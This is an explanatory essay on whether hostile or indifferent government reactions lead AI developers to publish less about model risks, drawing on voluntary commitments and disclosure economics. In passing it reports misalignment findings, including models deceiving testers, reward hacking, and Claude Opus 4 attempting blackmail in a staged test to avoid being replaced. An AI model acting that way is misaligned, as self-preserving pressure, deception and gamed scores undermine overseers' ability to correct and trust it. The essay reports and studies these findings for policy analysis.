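# Whether hostile or indifferent official reactions discourage AI developers from disclosing risks

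## What developers disclose about risk, and how officials can react

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. With a new model they usually publish a system card (or model card), a report on what the model can do, how the company tested it and what risks the tests found. Some findings are unwelcome, for example that a model gives real help with a cyberattack or deceives its testers. Companies have published much of this information by choice, so officials can affect what they disclose without passing a law. If officials call such findings scaremongering, ignore them, or use them against the company that published them, developers may publish less.

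### What a system card contains

The closest thing to an agreed list of what developers should disclose about risk comes from promises that seven companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Under the sixth promise in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a company publishes a report for each significant new model within scope. The report covers the company's safety evaluations, limits in the model's performance that affect where people should use it, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing (red-teaming), in which testers attack the model to find out what they can make it do. The companies agreed to give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, models that control physical systems through tools, and models that copy themselves.

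The two kinds of result that matter most here are dangerous-capability findings and misalignment findings. A dangerous-capability finding is a test result suggesting that the model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by lowering the skill needed to make a pathogen. A misalignment finding is evidence that the model pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend, such as deceiving its users or acting outside its permitted scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes intentional misuse of a system from unintended behaviour by the system, such as "pursuing the wrong goal".

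Dangerous-capability findings are less awkward to publish than findings that a model lied to testers. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous but also very good at software, so reporting this can double as advertising, and a suspicious official may read it that way. It is harder to see what a company gains commercially from disclosing that its model lied, except a reputation for candour.

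The sixth promise also has an escape clause, under which companies must include dangerous-capability evaluations in the public report only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". This is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. But a reader who finds a thin biology section cannot tell whether the company left out details because they were dangerous to publish or because they were bad news.

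### Three audiences, three decisions

A published card is available to everyone at once. Customers read it to decide where to use the model, and researchers, journalists, insurers, investors, officials and rival engineers read it for their own purposes. A developer can also disclose more to a smaller group than it does to the public.

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. NIST said the institute also planned to suggest safety improvements. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward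 safety* (2026) that the office, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

Developers may also disclose risks to their rivals. In the second of their 2023 commitments to the White House, companies promised to join a forum for sharing information on new capabilities, emerging risks and attempts to get around safeguards. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list six members of one such body, the Frontier Model Forum: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies may never make public what they share there.

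For each audience the developer makes three decisions, and fear of officials could bear on any of them.

1. Whether to test. Companies' written safety policies provide for evaluations that draw out a model's full abilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment, as the evaluation group METR found in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The same policies set conditions for halting development. A bad result therefore costs the company something even if nobody outside hears of it, and the simplest way to avoid holding a bad result is not to run the test.
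2. Whether to publish what the test found.
3. How much detail to give. A card can report that the company ran biology tests and judged the safeguards adequate, or it can give the tasks, the scores, the number of trials and the places where the safeguards failed.

A cut in detail would be the hardest of these to notice, because the card would still come out on time with all its headings. Brundage and colleagues say more generally that outsiders working from public information can rarely tell under what conditions an evaluation was run, or whether the company "softened or withheld" negative findings.

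### Which disclosures were voluntary in 2025

In 2025, nearly everything frontier developers in the United States disclosed about risk was voluntary, meaning that no federal law required it. These disclosures followed from two rounds of promises.

The first was the White House's 2023 set of eight commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. The July text applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a developer whose model trailed the leader's did not have to report on it. According to Wang and colleagues, the September version instead compared a model with the signing company's own best, which still left out cheaper or smaller releases. Nobody was responsible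 for checking compliance, and AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted at the time that the companies had not said who would hold them to account.

Wang and colleagues later broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, and gave a point for each indicator where they found sufficient evidence. The average score across 16 companies was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. These scores are a weaker measure of conduct than they appear, because only the sixth commitment required a company to publish anything about its performance. A company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored zero on them.

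The second round came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Mistral of France, Zhipu.ai of China and xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), centres on safety frameworks rather than system cards. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risk intolerable, and to hold back any model it could not keep below them. The signatories also reaffirmed public reporting of capabilities and limitations. They promised transparency except where information would increase risk or was commercially sensitive and its release would do disproportionate harm. They were to share what they could not publish with "trusted actors", including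 their home governments. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Besides making these promises, developers were subject to one federal reporting requirement, which lasted a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing very large models. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report to the government, but not to the public, on their training plans, their security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their red-team results on biological weapons,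 software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Until federal testing guidance existed, the requirement covered only the red-teaming on those subjects that a company "has conducted", so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

The order rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president compel information from industry. The Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, and that September it proposed quarterly reports, which it promised to keep confidential (Federal Register, 2024). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that little was publicly known about how the exchanges worked in practice, and that some of Donald Trump's backers, including the investor Marc Andreessen, had heavily criticised the scrutiny.

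Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that this immediately halted the requirement to share test results. According to CIO Dive's later summary, the administration said the rule was too burdensome and bad for innovation. In giving that reason, the administration objected to compulsion but did not ask companies to stop publishing.

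The commitments survived the revocation. Eight days after it, Amazon told the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University that was surveying the signatories, that it continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments". A press office's email a week into a new administration is weak evidence of what the company did, but it shows that Amazon saw no need to disown the commitments. So through 2025, a developer that published a card late or not at all, as happened more than once, broke at most a promise, except where the European Union's AI Act or the state laws that followed applied.

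### A scale of official reactions

Officials can answer a disclosure in at least seven ways.

| Reaction | What officials do | What changes for the company that disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Commend the company or the practice in public | Its reputation improves |
| Private engagement | Test the model or discuss the findings out of public view | It gains expert help and goodwill, and faces harder questions |
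| Silence | Make no visible response | Government gives it nothing, and the other costs of publishing remain |
| Public accusation | Question the company's honesty or motives | Its standing with agencies and customers may suffer |
| Investigation | Demand documents or testimony | It pays lawyers, and its own report may become evidence |
| Sanction | Restrict its products, sales or contracts | It loses revenue |
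| Compulsory reporting | Order every company above some threshold to report | Its rivals must report too |

Accusation, investigation and sanction count as hostile reactions here because each leaves the discloser worse off. Silence counts as indifference. Officials can also praise developers, as in July 2023, when Biden brought the seven signatories of the voluntary AI commitments to the White House. The fact sheet preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called their promises a "critical step". The best-known accusation came in October 2025, when David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering.

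Engaging privately with officials can also have drawbacks for developers. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to get closer cooperation on security, but possibly also more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-team results.

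Compulsory reporting differs from the other six reactions because it applies to companies whether or not they have disclosed risks voluntarily. A developer that already publishes a lot may welcome the requirement, because the developer would no longer be at a disadvantage as the only company publishing bad news.

Sanctions are the hardest to classify. The Congressional Research Service also records that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This can be read as punishment for candour or as a proper government response to a dangerous product. One possible test is whether officials would have acted the same way had they learned of the capability from a spy or a newspaper. If so, they were responding to the danger and not to the disclosure. But the company's incentive hardly depends on the answer. If officials learn of the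 danger from the company's own report, the report leads to the suspension, however good the officials' reasons.

### The causal claim

A chilling effect is a reduction in lawful speech or reporting caused by fear of the consequences. Here, the claim is that the same developer, with the same finding or the same chance to obtain one by testing, would disclose less if it expected officials to be hostile or indifferent than if it expected them to be receptive. That expectation can come from how officials have treated the developer or a rival.

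Official hostility would give developers a new reason not to disclose risks, while indifference would remove a reason to disclose them and let the existing drawbacks (staff time, help to competitors, material for plaintiffs' lawyers) decide the matter. Disclosure should therefore fall soon after a particular hostile reaction, most sharply at the company officials attacked and at companies that depend on federal business. Under indifference, it should decline slowly towards the minimum across the whole industry, with no clear starting date.

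If official reactions discourage disclosure, disclosure should start to fall only after such a reaction. The cuts should fall on the subjects officials objected to, while other sections, such as those on bias, stay the same length. Companies with more to lose from Washington should cut more. The strongest evidence would be internal messages or sworn testimony in which staff say they cut disclosures because of the reaction they expected. The claim would be weaker if the target of an accusation went on publishing as much as before, if the decline had begun earlier, or if companies that officials had praised cut just as deeply. Competition is an especially plausible alternative explanation, because a developer rushing to match another's model has less time to write the model card, regardless of what officials think.

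At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Hostility cannot explain this shortfall, because the British government was asking for the information and praising those who promised it. Any later failure to disclose has to be compared with this one before it is attributed to official hostility.

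The largest obstacle is that nobody outside a company can count the findings it did not publish. Suppose a model has $F$ real problems, the company's tests catch a share $t$ of them, and the company publishes a share $p$ of what it catches. Readers see only the product,

$$N = F \cdot t \cdot p.$$

The number of problems listed in a model card does not by itself show how candid the developer was. In a hypothetical example, a model has 20 problems, tests catch 80% of them, and the company publishes three quarters of those, so 12 appear in the card. Its more capable successor has 40 problems and tests again catch 80%, but the company, now nervous, publishes only three eighths of those. The card again lists 12 problems, although the company has published half as large a share of what it found. It is just as easy to mistake a shorter list for reduced candour, when the model may simply be safer.

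Some evidence of risk comes from sources other than a developer's own disclosures. Outside evaluators see models directly, though Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Employees, and sometimes the victims of an incident, know what the company left out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It recommended whistleblower protection, safe harbors for outside evaluators (rules that shield good-faith testers from some or all penalties) and a system for reporting harmful events after release. Each of these would bring out information without relying on the company to publish it.

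## When silence pays: the theory of voluntary disclosure

Readers cannot know how many findings a developer withholds, but they can draw conclusions from its silence. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much readers can infer this way. They began with a case in which a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news, because buyers assume the worst about anything it leaves out. They then worked out which changes to that case make silence worthwhile. Hostile and indifferent officials fit fairly easily into this theory, so it can be used to put illustrative numbers on the claim that they discourage disclosure.

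### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller knows how many are in it. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have earned more by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". Buyers pay only for the smallest number consistent with what he says, so he does best by disclosing the exact number.

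The same reasoning works for a group of companies. Suppose each company knows how safe its product is, and buyers at first assume that a silent company's product is of average safety. Every company with a safer product than average then gains by publishing. The products of the companies still silent are less safe on average, so the safest of these companies now gain by publishing too, and this continues until only the company with the least safe product has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

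Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds only unfavourable facts, so the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase.

Under these conditions a law against lying is enough, and no law needs to require disclosure. Grossman restricted his sellers to true statements partly to find out what a disclosure law would add to a law against fraud. But the conditions are strict. The seller must know the quality, buyers must know that the seller knows it, telling them must be free, and they must be able to check what the seller tells them. Milgrom pointed out that his own version lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is a strong assumption.

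### Adding a cost

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) dropped the assumption that disclosure is free, since publishing might, for instance, help competitors. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a silent company has bad news or middling news that was not worth the cost of publishing.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Let $v$ be the safety of a developer's AI model, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (very safe). The developer knows $v$. It gains $b$, through sales, recruitment or goodwill in government, for each unit of safety the audience believes the model has. Publishing reveals $v$ exactly and costs $c$. A developer that publishes ends up with $bv - c$, while a silent one gets $b$ times the audience's guess about the safety of silent developers' models.

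The safest developers publish and the least safe stay silent. Between them lies the disclosure threshold $v^*$, the level of safety below which a developer prefers silence. Silent developers are spread evenly from 0 to $v^*$, so the audience's best guess about any one of them is $v^*/2$. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

$$b v^* - c = b\,\frac{v^*}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v^* = \frac{2c}{b}.$$

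With $b = 1$ and $c = 0.1$ the threshold is 0.2, and the least safe 20% of developers stay silent. Official hostility raises $c$, because a developer that publishes now also risks accusations, lawyers' bills or lost contracts. Official indifference lowers $b$, because part of what a developer gained from a reputation for safety was better treatment by government. Doubling $c$ or halving $b$ has the same effect, and either one raises the silent share to 40%. (The formula holds while $c$ is below half of $b$. Above that, nobody publishes.)

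A penalty $s$ for staying silent, such as a fine, reduces the silent developer's payoff and changes the threshold to

$$v^* = \frac{2(c - s)}{b}.$$

| Situation | $c$ | $b$ | $s$ | Share silent | Audience's guess about a silent developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Hostility | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Indifference | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Hostility and indifference | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 80% | 0.40 |
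| Penalty for silence | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Hostility and a penalty for silence | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.10 |

In this example, only half of the rise from 20% to 40% comes directly from the higher cost. If the audience kept guessing 0.10 for silent developers, doubling the cost would raise the threshold only to 0.3. But once developers between 0.2 and 0.3 stop disclosing, the silent group contains safer models than before, so the audience's guess rises. A few more developers then stay silent, which raises the guess again, until the threshold reaches 0.4.

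In this model, every developer that publishes bears the cost $c$, although officials rarely attack a company for publishing good news. Suppose instead that hostility costs 0.1 to developers with $v$ below 0.5, whose reports alarm people, and nothing to the others. The threshold is still 0.2, because it depends only on the cost to a developer near the threshold, and that developer has fairly bad news.

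In the formula, the penalty $s$ falls on all silence, but a court is more likely to punish a company for hiding bad news. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that the risk of litigation over undisclosed bad news crowds out the disclosure of good news. The reason, judging by the title, is that when a company would face a lawsuit for hiding trouble, its silence is mildly reassuring, so it has less need to publish reassuring results. Marinovic and Varas still concluded that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information is proprietary. If a law punished AI developers for hiding bad news, a later drop in published good news would not show that they had become more secretive.

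### Doubt about whether there is anything to disclose

Unravelling also fails if the audience is unsure whether a company has any evidence, because a company with bad news can then pass for one with no news. Ronald Dye analysed this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985).

Take the same example, make publication free again, and suppose a developer has test results with probability one half. Silent developers without results have an average safety of 0.5. Silent developers that are hiding results have an average of $v^*/2$. Weighting each group by its size, the audience's guess about a silent developer is

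$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 v^* \cdot \tfrac{v^*}{2}}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 v^*}.$$

A developer at the threshold is indifferent when this guess equals $v^*$. That condition simplifies to $v^{*2} + 2v^* - 1 = 0$, which gives $v^* = \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$. So about 41% of the developers that have results hide them, even though publishing is free and nobody is hostile.

Even a little doubt about whether a developer has results lets many bad results stay hidden. If $m$ is the probability that a developer has no results, the same steps give a threshold of $\sqrt{m}/(1+\sqrt{m})$. When the audience is 90% sure that a developer has results, the worst 24% of those with results still hide them, and at 99% the worst 9% do.

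Hostility also has a smaller effect when outsiders are unsure whether a developer has results, because more of the developers with results are already hiding them. With even odds of having results and a publication cost of 0.1, 52% of the developers with results hide them, and doubling the cost raises this to 63%. When everybody knows that the developers have run the tests, the same doubling raises the share from 20% to 40%.

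### Choosing not to test

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a company has evidence, but AI developers decide whether to test and can foresee what they will have to do with the result.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that requiring disclosure can reduce it. When testing is free, a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested the product and is hiding the result, so the seller may as well test and publish. If the law requires sellers to publish what they know, buyers infer that a silent seller has not tested, and they have no reason to think its product worse than average.

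Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, extended the argument to tests that cost money, with some firms able to test more cheaply than others. Like Farrell in 1986 and Shavell in 1994, they found that testing is worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary. The firm can keep quiet about a bad result, and untested firms do worse because consumers suspect them of hiding one. Firms with bad results benefit because consumers can't tell them from firms that never tested, and the untested firms bear part of the cost.

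In the running example, a developer that is free to hide its results gains from a test only when the result beats the threshold $v^*$, and its average gain is $b(1 - v^*)^2/2$. With $b = 1$ and $v^* = 0.41$, that is about 0.17, so the developer will pay up to 0.17 to test. If a law forces it to publish every result, good and bad results cancel out on average and it will pay nothing. Polinsky and Shavell's firms, however, still gain something from testing under a mandatory rule, because they can adjust their prices to the results.

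Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers everything the firms know, but voluntary disclosure leads firms to find out more, including some good news that consumers can use. They found no simple condition that determines which rule is better.

Hostility can discourage testing even without a disclosure law. In the example with even odds, a publication cost of 0.1 reduces the gain from testing from 0.17 to 0.12, and a cost of 0.2 reduces it to 0.07. These figures keep the share of developers who test fixed at one half. If some developers respond by giving up testing, the audience will more readily believe that a silent developer is ignorant, and those who still test can hide their results more easily. In the product $F \cdot t \cdot p$ from the previous section, official hostility lowers both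 the share of problems that tests catch and the share of caught problems that the company publishes.

These amounts include only what a developer gains by showing results to outsiders. Developers also test to find faults they want to fix. Officials can't remove that motive, but they can make it risky to have the results on file. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state, unlike a private auditor, can find out whether a firm holds information, because it can compel testimony and issue subpoenas. That power makes a disclosure law enforceable, but it also means a company that expects an investigation is safer not knowing about a risk than knowing and keeping quiet.

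Government could try to fix this by requiring the tests as well. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be clearly better if government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. US rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test for longer or measure how toxic the smoke is. A rule that listed AI tests would have similar gaps, probably wider ones, because developers are still discovering how their models can misbehave.

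*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, applies the worry to AI companies, which can hide unfavorable evidence or avoid looking for it. Its author objects to making companies publish only safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe enough. He expects employees who have to argue for safety to become less likely to look for evidence of risk. He prefers a report that compiles the evidence for and against safety, including incidents and interviews with staff, and is reviewed by outsiders with no financial tie to the company. Reviewers with enough access would supply something close to Milgrom's verifiable statement that the company has reported everything it knows.

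But he warns that with such reviewers inside the company, staff may stop sharing evidence of risk with one another if they expect the reviewer to publish it. He calls this the company "burying its head in the sand". The incentive not to know then applies between departments as well as between the company and the public.

Companies that do test can still choose a test that reveals little. According to *Test Design*, a paper on the economics of certification, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate a market in which sellers choose what information to provide. A system card that reports only that a model stayed below the company's danger threshold resembles a pass/fail test. Officials who want scores and failure rates cannot assume that companies will disclose them voluntarily, even companies that do not fear the government.

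### Whether people distrust silence enough

The theory so far assumes that the audience is as suspicious of silence as it should be. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption with a simple experimental game. A sender held private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. The experimenters also asked both players what they believed.

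Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but they withheld more than they would have if every receiver had assumed the worst. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were right on average. Receivers' choices matched their own stated beliefs, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

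It is easy to add such people to the running example. Let a share $n$ of the audience take silence as no news at all and go on guessing 0.5, while the rest reason correctly. The threshold becomes

$$v^* = \frac{n + 2c/b}{1 + n}.$$

If a fifth of the audience is naive, 17% of developers stay silent even when publishing is free. At the original cost of 0.1, 33% stay silent, compared with 20% when no one is naive.

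Players in a repeated game can learn after each round what a silent sender was hiding. Readers of system cards probably get less feedback, because they learn what a card left out only if an incident, a leak or an outside test reveals it, perhaps months later. But many of these readers are specialists in reading such documents, and behaviour in a simple game is weak evidence of how a government agency or a large customer with its own security staff would read them. The experiment is better evidence that some people are not suspicious enough of silence, and that senders notice, than of how many system card readers would make that mistake.

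### How well the conditions fit AI developers

Of the theory's conditions, AI developers meet verification least well. Grossman contrasted a diamond seller, whose claim about weight anyone can check, with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its model gives no real help with making a pathogen is closer to the doctor's, because outsiders seldom know how the company tested it.

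Grossman's solution for such cases was a warranty. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car was built, but they can see it break down, so a seller of good cars can promise to pay for breakdowns. A seller who offers less than full cover reveals that the car is poor. Polinsky and Shavell find a related result under strict liability, where the firm pays for all harm however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation no longer need to know the risk. But if buyers can reduce the harm by taking care, the firm gains by publishing even bad news, because careful buyers reduce the harm it must pay for.

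Neither solution works well for the worst AI harms. A pandemic or an attack on a power grid would hurt mostly people who never bought the model, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

It is also unclear what counts as bad news. In the running example the audience always prefers a safer model, but a dangerous-capability finding can also advertise the model. If such a warning brings in business worth $g$, the net cost of publishing falls to $c - g$, and a developer might publish it despite considerable hostility from officials. If $g$ is larger than $c$, the audience would take silence as a sign of a weak model, and unravelling would lead developers to publish alarming results.

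Disclosing misalignment doesn't bring developers business the way disclosing dangerous capabilities can. So if official hostility is discouraging disclosure, reports of misalignment should become rarer before reports of dangerous capabilities do, unless officials object only to the capability reports.

By the same reasoning, if alarming results help a company commercially and nobody outside it can check them, officials should discount them, just as Grossman's patient discounts the doctor's boast. Calling a warning fear-mongering may be unfair to a particular company, but the general suspicion can still be sensible. Independent testing would address that suspicion better than more detailed publication by the company.

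In a second game of Milgrom's, the buyer can take in fewer facts than the salesman has. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. An official who reads only the summary of a long system card is in the buyer's position.

Official indifference may matter more than the halving of $b$ suggests. Milgrom's game also has an outcome in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman says, and the salesman, knowing this, says nothing informative. Neither can do better by changing course alone. Milgrom set this outcome aside as unnatural because it seems unreasonable for a buyer to ignore precise information relevant to the purchase. This behavior is less strange in a government. An administration that has decided in advance that risk reports are self-serving, or has assigned nobody to read them, behaves much like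 that buyer, so a developer has no reason to give it precise reports.

Finally, Grossman's seller deals with the buyer only once, whereas AI developers release model after model. A developer that has published biology results for its last five models has shown that it runs the tests, so outsiders will not assume that silence about the sixth means it has no results. In the notation above, its $m$ is close to zero. Outsiders can much more easily believe that a developer that has never published a card has no results to report. The companies with the longest record of disclosure would therefore lose the most by stopping outright, and if officials frightened them, one would expect their cards to become shorter and vaguer before they disappeared.

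### Poor cards and missing cards

Researchers, journalists and campaigners can discourage disclosure just as officials can. They read system cards critically, and a poor card gives them more to criticize than a missing one. Some people who want more outside scrutiny of the cards worry that if a company suffers more for a shoddy card than for no card, the criticism will fall on the more transparent companies and the others will learn to publish nothing.

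The formula with a penalty for silence supports them, since only the difference between $c$ and $s$ affects the threshold. Critics who add 0.05 to the cost of publishing, without increasing the penalty for silence, raise the silent share from 20% to 30%. If they increase both by 0.05, the share returns to 20%. So critics can be harsh on bad cards, provided that companies without cards fare at least as badly. In practice, a critic who objects to something a developer admitted in its card can name its competitors in the same article, ask whether they did the same thing, and point out that they have not said.

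The reply is that harsh criticism of published cards is useful, because a company can publish a card that looks complete but reveals little, and inexpert readers will give it credit unless somebody explains what is missing. Criticism raises the cost of publishing but also reduces the naive share of the audience. In the example with a fifth of the audience naive and a cost of 0.1, 33% of developers stay silent. If criticism left no naive readers but raised the cost to 0.15, 30% would stay silent, so the two effects nearly cancel. The same criticism would reduce disclosure if fewer readers were naive to begin with, and increase it if more were.

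Both sides can accept the advice to criticise missing cards at least as loudly as bad ones. This advice will have the least effect on a company whose customers and staff do not care what critics think, because a critic's $s$ is close to zero for that company.

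## What changed in system cards from 2025

If hostile or indifferent officials discourage developers from disclosing risks, the system cards published since early 2025 should come out longer after their models than earlier cards did, or contain less. In 2025, Google and xAI each released a leading model weeks before its card, and OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1. But in the same year Anthropic published a 124-page card, and by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all reporting problems with monitoring their newest models.

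### Late and missing cards in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. According to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, outsiders could not tell during those weeks whether Google had done any safety testing or whether the model had dangerous capabilities. Google had promised the Biden White House a public report on every significant new model, but the promise set no deadline, and some people argued that a late card still fulfilled it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that British lawmakers scrutinized the delay.

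OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, explaining that it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. The July 2023 commitments gave this explanation some support because they exempted models behind the industry's frontier. The drawback of such an exemption is that the company decides whether its own model needs a card. In the same week, OpenAI released o3, a stronger reasoning model, with a system card. If OpenAI had feared how officials would react to alarming results, it would have had more reason to hold back the card for o3. OpenAI's stated reason therefore explains the missing card better than fear of official reactions does.

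Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model in spring 2025, although it had published one for Llama 2. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

Late system cards predate 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its system card in August, while the Biden administration was in office and encouraging such reports. That delay was longer than Google's or xAI's a year later.

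The companies were also warning about other dangers. Transformer noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were then saying their models were "on the cusp" of helping non-experts make bioweapons. Google was warning that Gemini might reach a critical level of cyberattack capability within months. A company trying not to alarm Washington would be unlikely to raise those subjects.

### Anthropic's longest card, and what length is worth

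Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and its system card together in May 2025. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared that card with seven other release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published between 2023 and 2026. The Claude Opus 4 card covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task. It also included tests of the model's behaviour under pressure and pre-release assessments by outside organisations.

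In its system card for Opus 4, Anthropic reported two unfavourable results. It could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for weapons-related capability, so it released the model under stricter protections, called ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. In a staged scenario, the model also tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

Samadi judges a system card by whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a test result to a danger threshold, then to a safeguard, the remaining risk and the decision to release. Length doesn't guarantee this, and Samadi warns that a very full report can win readers' confidence before they have understood the limits of its evidence. OpenAI's 2024 card for o1 does well because OpenAI warned in it that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk, since better prompting or longer runs might draw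 out more ability, and that the version it tested might differ from the one it sold.

Other readers have criticized OpenAI's cards from that year more harshly. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who could not tell from the biology tests for o1-preview, an earlier release, whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk. The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Samadi's study is one person's reading of eight documents without a scoring scheme, so it can show how the cards differ but not establish a trend.

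### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The usual source for trends in AI developers' transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have published three times since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their flagship models. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model (such as training data and computing power), 30 concern the model itself (including its risks), and 36 concern its distribution and use. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their reports, which raised the average score by about 10 points.

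The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in the latest edition, from December 2025. The drop is a poor measure of how much any company changed, though Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises a broader Stanford report, presented it as a general decline in disclosure.

About two thirds of the headline drop comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored, not from any company disclosing less. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only about 5 or 6 points on average. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and several companies from 2024 are absent from the 2025 edition.

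The researchers also changed the indicators in 2025. Of the 100, 55 were new, 36 were modified, and 9 were unchanged. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now has to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for.

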